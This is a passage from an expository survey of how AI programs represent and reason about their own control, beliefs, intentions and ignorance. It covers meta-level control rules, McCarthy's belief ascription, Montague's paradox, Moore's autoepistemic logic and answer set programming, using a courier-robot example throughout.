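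Later researchers questioned how much PRODIGY gained from its experience. *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* argues that its success depended on finding nonrecursive explanations, which don't refer back to themselves. STATIC, a program that derives control rules by analysing the definition of a domain, matched PRODIGY's performance in each of Minton's domains without using training problems. This doesn't undermine the finding about computing time, but it suggests that a program may not need to observe itself solving problems to produce rules this good.

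The *COMPOSER* system replaced PRODIGY's way of estimating utility with a statistical one. It takes a random sample of training problems and improves the set of control rules step by step, judging each change by its measured effect on performance. This should deal better with redundant rules, since a rule that duplicates one already in use takes time to check but saves none.

### Noticing trouble while the program runs

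Utility estimates come from past problems, and conditions can change after the builder chooses the rules. Anderson and Perlis (2005), in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, propose that a program should also check its performance as it runs. They mention a driverless vehicle in a DARPA race that kept trying to drive through a fence it could not detect. If it had expected to move forward and detected that it wasn't moving, it could at least have tried something else.

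The metacognitive loop is a method with three steps. The program notes an anomaly, a difference between what it expected and what it observed. It assesses the anomaly by comparing it with a list of known types. It then guides a response into place, using a list of remedies for that type. If no type matches, it falls back on options such as asking for help, trial and error, or giving up.

Anderson and Perlis tested the loop on programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring rewards. Each program moved around an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. After 10,000 actions, the experimenters abruptly changed the rewards' values. Standard learners did worse after larger changes.

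A simple version of the loop tracked the average reward per turn, the average time between rewards, and the reward in each square. After three violations of its expectations, it discarded everything it had learned about how to act and started again. It beat the standard learners when the change was large. A more sophisticated version could also do nothing or make a small adjustment, such as exploring more for a while in case it was going round in circles. This version performed best overall, although it did less well after medium-sized changes.

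This is favourable evidence from an easy case, because the designers chose expectations about rewards and then changed the rewards. The experiment doesn't show how well the loop would handle a problem that its designers had not thought to monitor.

Anderson and Perlis also used the loop in a program that controls trains in response to typed requests. A user asks it to send "the Boston train" to New York, sees the wrong train leave, and types "No" followed by the same request. An earlier system would send the same train again. The improved system detects the contradiction, infers that it may have misidentified the train the user meant, and picks another train in Boston. If there isn't one, it prompts the user for the train's name.

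Like a meta-rule, the loop is worth using only if its benefits outweigh the time it takes, and monitoring takes time even when nothing is wrong. Anderson and Perlis therefore keep the loop simple and fast. It also monitors its own progress. Spending too long on a repair counts as an anomaly, and the program then postpones the goal, abandons it or seeks help.

### When control rules are worth writing

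The courier's builder has two rules to choose between and could always rank one above the other. Davis thought an order set by hand might be adequate unless the best order often changed with the situation. Explicit control rules become more attractive when many rules match at once, when builders keep changing the rule base, and when experts can say what makes one line of reasoning more promising than another. Attaching each control rule to a particular goal also helps, because the program then spends time checking the rule only when it works on that goal.

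The case is strongest when a poor choice would waste a lot of computation. Davis cites a chess program by David Wilkins that used knowledge of the game to plan up to 19 single moves ahead while examining only 109 positions. Wilkins estimated that some of the best chess programs of the time would have had to examine about 10¹⁴ positions to find the same move. A robot may also need to choose carefully because it can't undo its actions. If the courier drives the wrong way with a low battery, it can't recover the lost charge by searching faster.

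A builder can check whether control rules are failing by running the same problems with and without them and comparing the total time. Counting only the options the program explores is misleading, because that number can fall while the time spent checking rules rises. Time limits can also mislead. Suppose a tester stops every run after 1,000 steps, and two problems would take 100 and 5,000 steps without the control rules but 300 and 900 with them. The tester records 1,100 steps without the rules and 1,200 with them, and concludes that the rules do harm, although they cut the full work from 5,100 steps to 1,200.

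An individual rule is suspect if the program checks it often but rarely applies it. The builder can remove the rule, run the problems again, and leave it out if the total time falls. Removing rules one at a time is safer. With the five redundant rules above, each of the first four removals saves 5 steps per decision, but removing the last rule adds 15.

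## Stating what a machine believes and intends

The courier's control rule prefers the delivery when there is a charging point near the pharmacy. Suppose the city removed that charging point last week. The rule then sends the courier the wrong way, and a builder might explain the mistake by saying that the courier believed the charging point was still there. This explanation requires no change to the program. But for the courier itself to doubt that the charging point is there, it needs sentences in its memory about what it believes. John McCarthy worked on both problems, starting with how an outsider can describe a machine's beliefs.

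### When to ascribe beliefs to a machine

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. But it is useful only when it helps somebody understand the machine's structure, its past or future behaviour, or how to repair it. He thought ascription was most straightforward for machines of known structure, but most useful for those whose structure people know little about.

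Describing a program's beliefs and intentions is useful even to someone who has its complete listing. A technician with the listing usually can't see the program's state at a given moment, and a simulation might run a billion times too slowly. In McCarthy's example, a time-sharing system, which divides one computer among many users, will not run somebody's program. Perhaps the system believes that this user has just had a turn, or that the user's quota has run out. A technician can test these hypotheses with little knowledge of the system's internals, then look only for where the system stores the false belief and what produced it.

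### Criteria for a good belief predicate

McCarthy wrote B(s, p) for the claim that a machine in state s believes the sentence p. For the courier, s might be the contents of its memory and p might be "there is a charging point near the pharmacy". The machine doesn't have to store p in any form, since the person describing the machine chooses the language p is written in.

Somebody who knows how a particular machine works can write a definition of B for it by hand. McCarthy thought that a single definition for every machine in every environment was impossible. He proposed criteria for judging a candidate B instead. A good B ascribes the beliefs that people would expect the machine to have, whether or not those beliefs are true. He preferred a B under which:

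- the beliefs include sufficiently obvious consequences of one another;
- new beliefs come from inference, observation or communication, and the whole set does not change too quickly;
- the beliefs are as consistent as possible;
- the machine does what it believes will achieve its goals;
- the machine believes what it asserts, unless it has a goal that involves lying;
- the set of beliefs is no larger than it needs to be to account for the behaviour.

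He added that some machines will need introspective beliefs, such as the belief that they do not know how to fly to Boston. The preference for small sets of beliefs rules out ascribing any to a stone, because a stone does nothing that a belief could explain.

When more than one B meets the criteria, which may happen, McCarthy counted a machine as believing p only if it does so under every reasonably good candidate. He expected serious differences between candidates to be rare, and compared the problem to solving a cryptogram. Nobody proves that a cryptogram's solution is unique, but a second one almost never turns up unless the message is very short.

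### The thermostat

McCarthy's best-known example is a simple thermostat that turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He ascribes only three possible beliefs to it, "the room is too cold", "the room is too hot" and "the room is OK", along with the goal that the room should be OK. The thermostat has no beliefs about the weather, or even about whether the heat is on. It also has no introspective beliefs, so it does not believe that it believes the room is too hot.

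A slightly richer B would give the thermostat one belief about the actual temperature and another about the right temperature. McCarthy was unsure which version was better, but he would choose one with beliefs about the temperature if he wanted to discuss errors in the thermometer. He conceded that people can understand thermostats perfectly well without ascribing beliefs to them, but he used the example because it shows clearly what ascription involves.

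The philosopher John Searle rejected the idea that thermostats have beliefs in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He wrote that the study of the mind starts from facts such as that humans have beliefs and thermostats don't, so any theory that denies this is false. He acknowledged that he was asserting this without argument. He said a real belief would need, among other things, conditions under which it is satisfied and the possibility of being strong or weak, anxious or secure. He also warned that if thermostats have beliefs then "the mind is everywhere", and AI could no longer explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers.

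McCarthy's draft reply, *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), called this a misunderstanding, since he had not claimed that telephones and light switches have beliefs. Ascribing beliefs to a system is useful, he argued, only when beliefs that fit the criteria are the best way to express what somebody knows about it, as is sometimes true of thermostats. If a child is told that a candle held under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, the child will correctly predict that the furnace will go off. McCarthy compared thermostats to the numbers 0 and 1. Nobody needs a number system to count one object, but leaving out 0 and 1 would make the system worse.

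The criteria exclude most objects, so the reply answers the charge that minds would be everywhere. McCarthy had already remarked that it is hard to ascribe beliefs to cars, although they are more complex than thermostats. But the reply doesn't show that a thermostat has beliefs in the same sense as a person. Searle wanted the difference between mental and non-mental systems to lie in the systems themselves, while McCarthy's test depends on what an observer finds helpful to say.

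A builder can leave that dispute open, because ascribing beliefs to a machine gives it no new abilities. As McCarthy says, the structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" belongs to our language and not to the thermostat's. The thermostat works the same way whichever B an observer chooses, so B lacks the causal connection that a self-representation needs. In McCarthy's own house, the upstairs rooms overheated because a valve had stuck and a controller could not shut off the hot water. An observer could work this out, but the heating system had no representation of the failure, so it could not report the problem or adapt to it.

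### What a robot should observe about itself

By McCarthy's definition, a machine introspects when it comes to have beliefs about its own mental state. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995) sketches a robot that stores everything it knows as sentences of logic. The robot can reason with a sentence only once it is in a part of memory that McCarthy called its consciousness. Some sentences arrive there automatically, such as a report that somebody has entered the room, and others come from the robot observing itself. It should be able to observe its body and power supply, for instance, and keep a journal of its past beliefs and actions.

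The robot should also observe its goals. Many programs keep a stack of subgoals and always work on the top one. The courier's stack might contain "deliver the parcel", then "reach the pharmacy", then "cross the bridge". McCarthy (1997), in *Todd Moody's Zombies*, pointed out that the stack must be "observable and not merely obeyable". If the courier can only obey its stack, it can't form the sentence "I am crossing the bridge in order to reach the pharmacy", so when the pharmacy cancels its order, the courier can't infer that crossing the bridge has become pointless.

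Observing its own intentions helps a robot narrow its options. If a courier robot can establish that it intends to go to the pharmacy, it can ignore roads that lead elsewhere.

A robot also needs to know how it arrived at its beliefs. McCarthy expected most of the important ones to come from nonmonotonic reasoning, which draws conclusions that later information can overturn. The courier may assume that the bridge is open because nobody has reported otherwise. Programs called reason maintenance systems already recorded the grounds for each belief and withdrew the belief when its grounds failed. McCarthy objected that these records were not sentences the program could reason with. If the bridge closed, such a program could withdraw its estimate of the journey time, but it could not reason that many of its beliefs came from the same old map and that the map was therefore worth checking.

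Finally, the robot should be able to treat its entire mental state up to the present as an object to think about. In their workshop report, Amir and colleagues use McCarthy's example of a fish to show the benefit of such abilities. Unlike a fish, a self-aware swimming robot could review its past swimming so as to swim better, take advice from a more experienced swimmer, and consider how to design a better swimmer.

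### The mental situation calculus

To reason about its own mental state, a robot needs a notation for how that state changes. The situation calculus, which McCarthy developed with Patrick Hayes, already provided such a notation for the physical world. In it, s′ = result(e, s) means that situation s′ results when event e occurs in situation s. A fluent is a condition that can differ from one situation to another, such as the courier's location.

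In a set of working notes, McCarthy (1985), in *Mental situation calculus*, applied the same idea to situations in the mind. The fluents include what the agent believes and what its goals are, and the events include learning a fact from outside and deducing one. In simplified notation, the courier might describe a change in its beliefs like this:

```
believes(bridge-open, m1)
m2 = result(learn(bridge-closed), m1)
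believes(bridge-closed, m2)
```

The third line follows from the first two only if the builder also supplies axioms about the effects of each mental event, for example that learning a fact adds it to the agent's beliefs and removes any belief that contradicts it. A mental situation can also contain information about the beliefs, such as which ones depend on others or that the agent observed something at ten o'clock.

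Some mental events are actions the agent can choose, such as adopting an intention or dropping one. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, gives postponing a goal as an example. Suppose a program has to colour a map of the United States in four colours so that no neighbouring states match. California has only three neighbours, so a colour will always be available for it, and the program can leave it until last. With California set aside, Arizona has only three neighbours, so the program can postpone it too. Eventually the program has postponed every state, and it can then colour them all without undoing a choice.

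McCarthy hoped to use the calculus to control reasoning, the job that Davis gave to meta-rules. One of his examples is a search for an airport that would get a traveller from Monterey, California, to Denver within four hours. Before it lists any airports, the program should recognise that many are within flying distance of Denver but few are within driving distance of Monterey. It can then list the few and check the flights from each. To decide this by reasoning, the program needs sentences about its goal and the likely size of each search. McCarthy wrote down only the beginnings of such sentences, and in a later draft with the same title, *Mental situation calculus* (1985), he admitted that the article mainly advocated an approach and did not demonstrate its success.

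The 2004 notes add that some mental fluents are observable, and that the agent is aware of these and their values. McCarthy preferred to write Holds(Hungry, s) rather than Hungry(s), because the first form makes hunger an object that the agent can compare with thirst or boredom. People can observe their intentions but not the underlying state of their brains. A programmer can make every part of a program's memory readable, so the programmer decides which fluents a machine can observe. McCarthy suggested looking for fluents that last a long time and lead to other beliefs and to actions.

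### Two sentences about a low battery

McCarthy doubted that "I am aware that I am aware" was of much use to a machine. He expected more from sentences of the form "if X happens, I will be aware of Y", and gave a pair of them about a battery. Here they are for the courier, in simplified notation:

```
(1) Knows(Courier, for every s: LowBattery(s) → Aware(LowBattery, s))
(2) Knows(Courier, not for every s: LowBattery(s) → Aware(LowBattery, s))
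```

The first means that the courier knows it will notice whenever its battery is low (say, below 35 per cent charge). Before it sets off, it looks through its consciousness and finds no sentence reporting a low battery. It knows it would be aware of a low battery, so it can observe only its own mind and conclude that the battery is not low.

The second sentence means that the courier knows its battery could be low without its noticing, perhaps because a sensor is broken. The absence of a warning no longer proves that the battery has enough charge, so the courier has to find out in some other way. If it left the depot fully charged, uses 5 per cent of its charge per kilometre and has driven 14 kilometres, it can calculate that 30 per cent remains and conclude that it should consider recharging.

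A courier with neither sentence in memory couldn't draw the first conclusion either, but it would have no particular reason to make the second calculation, so the negative sentence is worth storing.

The two sentences don't specify how the courier should move from one to the other. Suppose the gauge sticks at 60 per cent while the first sentence is still in memory. The courier will go on inferring that its battery is fine, and the sentence about its own reliability will make the error worse. McCarthy wrote "Knows", and only true things can be known, but a program's memory can't guarantee that what it stores as known is true. Something else has to detect the fault, for instance by checking whether the reading has changed over the past few kilometres.

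### Intention as choice with commitment

Intentions need a definition of their own, because an agent can want something, or expect to do it, without intending it. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, built one from beliefs and goals. The agent first chooses which of the possible futures it prefers, and its goals are whatever holds in all the futures it has chosen. It then has a persistent goal that p if:

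1. it believes that p is false now and has the goal that p will become true; and
2. it will not drop this goal until it believes either that p is true or that p can never be true.

An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of doing that action immediately after believing that it is about to do it. The belief condition rules out accidents. If the courier bumps into a doorbell and rings it, it has not carried out an intention to ring the bell.

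The definition handles the problem of side effects. In their lecture slides, Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2017) give the example of somebody who intends to go to the dentist and believes that this involves pain, but doesn't intend the pain. The courier intends to deliver a parcel and believes that the trip will drain its battery. The battery is drained in every future the courier has chosen, so a drained battery counts as one of its goals. If the courier discovered a road that would recharge the battery on the way, it would drop this goal immediately, without believing that draining the battery had become impossible. Under the second condition, an agent can't drop a persistent goal for that reason, so the courier never intended to drain its battery. Without this distinction, a program that reads its own intentions might try to drain its battery faster, for example by turning on its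 headlights.

The second condition also keeps a robot from dropping a goal just because it expects to achieve it. If the courier trusts itself to carry out its intentions, it believes that the parcel will arrive, and it might conclude that it has nothing left to do. Under the definition, it can drop the goal only once it believes that the parcel has arrived or can never arrive.

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) call an agent fanatical if it follows these two conditions strictly. Such an agent would continue to the pharmacy even after the pharmacy had cancelled the order, because delivery would still be possible. Cohen and Levesque also allowed for relativised commitment, in which the agent may drop a goal when another specified condition holds, such as a cancellation. Rao and Georgeff treated intention as a basic notion alongside belief and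 desire instead of defining it in terms of them.

### Belief as a predicate or as an operator

A builder can write "the courier knows that the bridge is open" in logic in two main ways. One is to treat knowing as a predicate, which applies to things as "is red" does. Here the thing is a sentence, which the builder refers to by quoting it: Knows('the bridge is open'). The other is to treat knowing as a modal operator, which attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, to form a longer one.

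Ordinary logic can't be used unchanged to state what a machine believes or intends. If Mike's telephone number is 555-0142, ordinary logic allows a program to replace either expression with the other wherever it occurs. *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?* (McCarthy, 2004) showed that this would turn "I don't know Mike's telephone number" into "I don't know 555-0142", which makes no sense. A modal logic can forbid such replacements after an operator such as "knows". Quotation prevents them because the quoted text stays as it is. McCarthy proposed treating the concept of Mike's telephone number as an object distinct from the number.

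A belief predicate that applies to sentences lets a program refer to beliefs without listing them. The courier can store "some of the sentences I believe came from the broken gauge". The usual modal operators can't express this because they have no variable that could stand for a whole sentence. This is a strong reason to use the predicate when designing a robot that is supposed to examine where its beliefs came from.

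### Montague's contradiction

However, the logician Richard Montague showed in 1963 that two natural assumptions about a knowledge predicate lead to a contradiction. The first is that whatever the courier knows is true. The second is that the courier knows everything that can be proved, including everything proved from the first assumption.

The proof needs a sentence D that is equivalent to "the courier knows not-D". Such a sentence doesn't require the word "this". Here is one in English:

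> "Forms a sentence whose negation the courier knows when it follows its own quotation" forms a sentence whose negation the courier knows when it follows its own quotation.

The quoted phrase, placed after its own quotation, is the whole sentence, so the sentence describes itself. A language that can name its own sentences and describe how to join pieces of text can express D in the same way. The proof then goes as follows:

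1. D is true exactly when the courier knows not-D.
2. Suppose D is true. Then the courier knows not-D.
3. Whatever the courier knows is true, so not-D is true. This contradicts the supposition, so D is not true.
4. Steps 1 to 3 are a proof of not-D. The courier knows whatever can be proved, so it knows not-D.
5. By step 1, D is true, which contradicts step 3.

Replacing knowledge with belief avoids step 3, because beliefs can be false. A similar problem arises if the courier believes that its own beliefs are true. It can then go through steps 1 to 3 in its own reasoning and come to believe not-D. If it notices that it believes not-D, it will also conclude D, so its beliefs will contradict each other even though the world contains no contradiction. Löb's theorem places a related limit on programs that reason about their own proofs.

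### Repairs

Using a modal operator avoids the contradiction because the language can't express D. In an ordinary modal sentence, the part that follows the operator is always shorter than the whole, so a sentence can't contain itself. But the language also can't express general statements about beliefs. In 1988 Donald Perlis, who later worked on the metacognitive loop, pointed out that the contradictions come back if a builder adds enough machinery for self-reference to a modal logic, so the operator alone doesn't prevent them.

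McCarthy's paper on ascription mentions a simple restriction for predicates, which limits the sentences a machine can believe to a part of the language used to describe it. That part leaves out the self-references that cause trouble. The restriction suits an outside observer, who can use the larger language. A robot that describes itself would need both the larger language and the restricted part, and it could state some sentences that it could not be said to believe.

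Jim des Rivières, who had worked on implementing 3-Lisp, and Hector Levesque found a narrower restriction in 1986. They kept the predicate and the whole language but limited the assumptions about knowledge to sentences that correspond to sentences of modal logic. The courier can apply "whatever I know is true" to "the bridge is open" or "I do not know that the bridge is open". It can still state D, but D has no modal counterpart, so step 3 doesn't go through. On ordinary sentences, the predicate is then as reliable as modal logic. However, sentences about beliefs in general also lack modal counterparts, so the assumptions don't cover even the harmless ones.

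Perlis's own repair, from 1985, left self-reference unrestricted and weakened the notion of truth. In his system, a sentence and the claim that it is true are equivalent in most cases. The exceptions involve sentences that deny the truth of other sentences, and some paradoxical sentences can be neither true nor false. If knowledge is true belief, the courier can believe not-D without knowing it, because neither D nor not-D counts as true, and step 4 fails. Oddly, the courier can prove not-D but can't call it true. In exchange, it can make general statements about its beliefs and reason with them.

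The restriction by des Rivières and Levesque is probably enough for a robot whose self-knowledge consists of sentences like the low-battery pair, since those sentences never refer to themselves. Perlis's approach is more attractive if the robot has to reason about all its beliefs at once.

The assumption that an agent knows everything provable is unrealistic in any case. Schubert (2005), in *Some Knowledge Representation and Reasoning Requirements for Self-Awareness*, instead counts as believed whatever a limited retrieval procedure can find, even if finding it takes considerable computation. Most people believe that Copenhagen is north of Rome, though they have never considered it, but they don't believe that 4567 is prime without working it out. This definition makes the machine's beliefs computable, but it doesn't reliably solve Montague's problem, because a limited reasoner could well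 complete the five-step proof.

### What researchers built

McCarthy's robot remained a design. In 1979 he wrote that programs did little interesting introspection because programmers did not yet know how to make a program examine itself usefully. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States*, McCarthy (1995) reported that no program had the kind of self-consciousness he described, though some had components of it. The paper offered only fragments of a logical language for the purpose. In 2004 he still thought the work might require programming facilities whose nature nobody knew. He expected it to need an old feature of Lisp, the treatment of programs as data, which most newer languages had abandoned.

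Other researchers built parts of the design. CASSIE, a program from the State University of New York at Buffalo, stores its knowledge in a logic that includes a term for CASSIE itself. According to Amir and colleagues, it has beliefs about itself and others, remembers its actions and reports them in the right tense, and uses the words "I", "you" and "here" correctly. Schubert's group built EPILOG, which reasons in a logic designed to be nearly as expressive as English. His paper includes a transcript of a small example in which EPILOG uses knowledge about its own categories of knowledge.

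The DARPA workshop of 2004 set a higher standard, which its organisers called explicit self-awareness. This requires a system to have a full model of itself, including its history, abilities, goals and knowledge, in a form that its general reasoning can use and that it can communicate to others. Neither self-monitoring nor self-explanation (recounting and justifying what the system did) requires such a model. The organisers gave the example of a system that could say "When I said X, I meant Y" and would know when it was appropriate to say so. They wrote that no existing system had enough self-awareness to do this.

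They also proposed problems that researchers could use to measure progress. One was Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which the players see only their own pieces and a referee announces captures and illegal moves. To play well, a program has to reason about what its opponent knows and the gaps in its own knowledge.

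## Concluding that one does not know

The courier needs to know whether the bridge on the way to the pharmacy is open. If its memory contains a report that the bridge opened this morning and will stay open all day, it can deduce that the bridge is open. If its memory doesn't settle the question, it should stop searching its memory and go and look. But first it has to conclude that neither "the bridge is open" nor "the bridge is closed" follows from what it believes.

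### Why ignorance is harder to prove than a fact

McCarthy's example is a robot that wants somebody's telephone number. The robot can show that it knows the number by finding just one proof from the sentences in its memory, but to show that it doesn't know the number, it has to establish that no such proof exists.

A theorem of Kurt Gödel's limits a robot's ability to prove that it does not know something. Contradictory beliefs imply every sentence, so a robot that proves "my beliefs do not imply that Mike's number is 555-0142" has also proved that its beliefs are consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent theory containing basic arithmetic can prove its own consistency. A program with only a few yes-or-no facts in memory can avoid the problem by checking every combination of true and false, but McCarthy wanted robots to reason in a much richer language.

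McCarthy proposed using relative consistency, an idea Gödel had used in 1940 to show that adding certain disputed axioms to set theory creates no contradiction unless set theory already contains one. The robot likewise proves only that if its beliefs are consistent, the number does not follow from them.

Suppose the robot believes that Mike has a telephone, that telephone numbers have seven digits, and that Ann's number is 555-0199. If these beliefs are consistent, there is a possible situation in which all three are true. Changing Mike's number in that situation to any other seven digits leaves all three true, so the beliefs do not imply any particular number for Mike. The argument would fail if the robot also believed that Mike and Ann share a telephone, because changing Mike's number alone would make that belief false. The robot could then deduce Mike's number from Ann's.

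The condition that the robot's beliefs are consistent probably does little harm. McCarthy wanted the robot to recognise when its memory could not decide a question, so that it would look for the answer elsewhere. If its beliefs are inconsistent, it can derive every possible number, so looking up the right one is still sensible.

### The elder brother

In *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics*, Robert Moore (1985) explained why he believed he had no elder brother, although his parents had never told him so. He reasoned that he would know if he had one, and he didn't know of one. Moore called this autoepistemic reasoning, or reasoning about one's own knowledge or beliefs.

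He distinguished it from default reasoning, which draws plausible conclusions from incomplete evidence. Someone who believes that most MIT graduates are eldest sons might conclude by default that a particular graduate is one. That conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, whereas the conclusion about the brother must be true if its premises are.

New information can overturn either conclusion, but for different reasons. The default conclusion was tentative from the start. The autoepistemic conclusion depends on the sentence "I don't know of an elder brother", which, like "I am hungry", can be true for one speaker and false for another. Its truth depends on everything else the speaker believes, so a new belief can make it false.

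Moore thought that Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle had confused the two kinds of reasoning in their earlier logic. Their formula lets a program infer that a bird can fly whenever this is consistent with what it believes, and McDermott read it as "most birds can fly". Moore pointed out that the formula means something much stronger, that every bird can fly unless the program can show that it cannot. The courier's builder could make the same mistake by writing "if the bridge were closed, I would know" when the evidence supports only "the bridge is usually open".

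### Stable expansions

In Moore's logic, Lp means "I believe p". Let A be the agent's premises and T be everything it ends up believing. T is a stable expansion of A if:

```
T = all logical consequences of
      A
      + Lp for every p in T
      + not-Lp for every p outside T
```

The definition requires T to be stable, a condition from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. The agent must have drawn every conclusion it can from its beliefs and from reflecting on them. A stable set could still contain an arbitrary belief, such as that the bridge is made of glass, so Moore also required T to be grounded in A, meaning that it contains only the consequences listed above. He proved that if T is grounded and the premises are true, all the agent's beliefs are true.

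In a consistent stable expansion, the agent is never wrong about whether it believes something. It believes Lp exactly when it believes p, and not-Lp exactly when it does not believe p. Moore also proved that an agent's beliefs about the world, those without any L, determine all its other beliefs.

Because T appears in its own definition, a program can't simply build T by adding one conclusion after another. It might add not-Lp and later derive p. Instead, it can guess which beliefs it will have and check the guess. *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Autoepistemic Logic* (2010) uses a result of Ilkka Niemelä's, by which the guess has to cover only the L-sentences that occur in the premises:

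```
for each way of marking those L-sentences true or false:
    add Lp to A for each one marked true, and not-Lp for each marked false
    accept the guess if p now follows wherever Lp is marked true
                    and does not follow wherever Lp is marked false
```

Let p be "the bridge is closed" and q be "the bridge is open". Each of the following premises contains one L-sentence, so each has two guesses to check.

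| Premise | Guess that the courier doesn't believe p | Guess that it believes p | Expansions |
|---|---|---|---|
| If not Lp, then q | p does not follow: accept | p does not follow: reject | One |
| If Lp, then p | p does not follow: accept | p follows: accept | Two |
| If not Lp, then p | p follows: reject | p does not follow: reject | None |

The courier uses "if not Lp, then q" to reason as Moore did about his brother. It doesn't believe the bridge is closed, so it concludes that the bridge is open and sets off. If the dispatcher then reports a closure, p becomes a premise, and the only expansion contains p but not q.

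The premise "if Lp, then p" lets a belief support itself. In one expansion, the courier has no opinion about the bridge. In the other, it believes that the bridge is closed, and its only ground is that it believes so. It could then take a long detour to avoid a closure that nobody reported. Every stable expansion contains "if Lp, then p" even when it is not a premise, since an ideally rational agent believes that each of its beliefs is true. The harm comes from making it a premise. If a builder did this for every sentence, the courier could come to believe anything.

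A builder could write "if not Lp, then p" by mistake. Suppose a cautious one means to write "if I don't believe that the bridge is open, it is closed", but types "closed" both times. If the courier doesn't believe that the bridge is closed, the premise gives it a reason to. Once it believes this, the premise no longer applies and the belief has no support. A program that kept revising its beliefs to fit would alternate forever between believing that the bridge is closed and not believing it, so it should report a fault in its premises instead. The premise the builder intended has one expansion.

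Having several expansions is not always a fault. Suppose the courier will take the ferry unless it believes it will take the bridge, and the bridge unless it believes it will take the ferry. These premises have two expansions, one for each route. The courier can accept either. An observer who knows only the premises can rely only on what both expansions contain, such as the conclusion that the courier will take one of the two routes.

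### Ruling out beliefs that support themselves

*Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* (2011) argues that self-supporting beliefs are possible because Moore's definition lets an agent assume its complete set of beliefs at the start and then check that the set is coherent. It also argues that default logic, an older system by Raymond Reiter, matches Moore's intentions better. In default logic, a rule's ordinary conditions need support that does not depend on the rule's own conclusion.

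*On The Relation Between Default and Autoepistemic Logic* (Kurt Konolige, 1988) also compared the two systems and found that default logic has context-dependent elements too, although Moore had contrasted the two on this point. Konolige kept Moore's logic but strengthened its groundedness requirement. An expansion is moderately grounded if no other stable set containing the premises has strictly fewer beliefs about the world. This requirement rules out the expansion of "if Lp, then p" in which the courier believes that the bridge is closed, because having no opinion about the bridge also satisfies the premise.

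Moderate groundedness does not rule out every self-supporting belief. Suppose the courier has both "if Lp, then p" and "if not Lp, then q", where p means that the bridge is closed and q that it is open. In one expansion the courier believes p, and in the other it believes q. Neither set of beliefs includes the other, so both meet the condition, although the belief in p still supports itself. Konolige's stricter condition, strong groundedness, rejects the expansion containing p because the agent must be able to derive p without first assuming Lp. However, strong groundedness depends on how the builder writes the premises, so two logically equivalent versions can give different results.

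In *All I know*, Hector Levesque introduced an operator that means "this is all I know". If all the courier knows is that the pharmacy closes at six, it must treat every situation in which the pharmacy closes at six as possible. The bridge is open in some of these situations and closed in others, so the courier can conclude that it doesn't know whether the bridge is open. Moore had to describe an agent's ignorance from outside the language, by referring to the sentences missing from T. With Levesque's operator, a program can state within the language that it knows nothing else, and reason about what follows. But the sets of beliefs that satisfy the operator correspond to Moore's stable expansions, so self-supporting beliefs are still possible.

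Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses took a different approach to knowing only a given formula. They called a formula honest if, of all the states of knowledge that include it, there is one in which the agent knows least about the world. "Either I know that the bridge is open or I know that it is closed" is dishonest, because an agent for whom it is true must know one or the other and so cannot know only that formula. This approach eliminates the self-supporting belief, since someone who knows only "if I know p, then p" knows nothing about p. But it also makes "If I had an elder brother, I would know" dishonest, because that premise is compatible with knowing that one has an elder brother and with knowing that one hasn't, and neither state contains less knowledge than the other. A builder who wants the courier to draw conclusions from the absence of a report therefore needs Moore's or Levesque's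 approach.

### The cost of checking, and answer set programming

The number of possible guesses doubles with each L-sentence in the premises, so 20 of them give 1,048,576. Checking a guess can also be slow, because the program has to show that some sentences do not follow from others, and nobody knows an efficient general method for that. According to *Fixpoint 3-valued semantics for autoepistemic logic*, deciding whether a set of premises has any expansion is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. As far as anyone knows, even a program that could answer any question of ordinary logical consequence in one step would therefore need exponentially many steps in the worst case. Deciding whether a sentence belongs to at least one expansion, or to all of them, is comparably hard.

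A program can avoid the guessing if it accepts a less complete answer. It starts with every L-sentence undetermined, settles those whose value doesn't depend on the ones still undetermined, and repeats until nothing changes. For "if not Lp, then q", nothing could make p follow, so the program settles on not-Lp and then derives q. For the other two premises in the table, it leaves Lp undetermined. *Reiter's Default Logic Is a Logic of Autoepistemic Reasoning* proves that the result never contradicts an expansion, and that if the method settles every L-sentence, it has found the only expansion.

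Answer set programming uses a restricted form of Moore's logic. A programmer might write:

```
open :- not closed.
```

This means that the bridge is open if the program cannot derive that it is closed. Reading "not closed" as "I do not believe that the bridge is closed" turns the rule into the premise "if not Lp, then q". According to *A Hierarchy of Tractable Subsets for Computing Stable Models*, Charles Elkan showed in 1990 that the stable models of such a program, the sets of facts it accepts as solutions, match the expansions of the translated premises. Only conditions with "not" become L-sentences, so the rule "closed if closed" becomes a tautology and can't produce a self-supporting belief. For programs with one conclusion per rule, deciding whether a stable model exists is NP-complete, which is easier than the general problem if a widely held conjecture is true.

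A set of rules can have several expansions, so programmers use them to solve search problems by writing rules whose stable models are the solutions. Spack, which supercomputing centres use to install scientific software, has used the answer set solver clingo since 2021 to choose compatible versions of packages. In such uses, "not" helps to describe the possible combinations, and the program isn't reasoning about gaps in its own information as McCarthy's robot would.

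An ordinary answer set program also has difficulty representing that it does not know something. If it has one stable model in which the bridge is open and another in which it is closed, a rule that applies when neither is true never fires, because one of them is true in each model. Michael Gelfond's epistemic specifications add conditions that refer to all the stable models at once. The courier's builder can then write a rule that sends it to look at the bridge if neither "open" nor "closed" is true in every model. Researchers have proposed several competing definitions of what such programs mean, and *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021) shows that two of them are closely related to Moore's logic.

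### An agent that has not finished thinking

Moore's agent believes every logical consequence of its premises. Moore acknowledged that this requires unlimited time and memory, and described his logic as an ideal that rational agents should approach as their resources increase.

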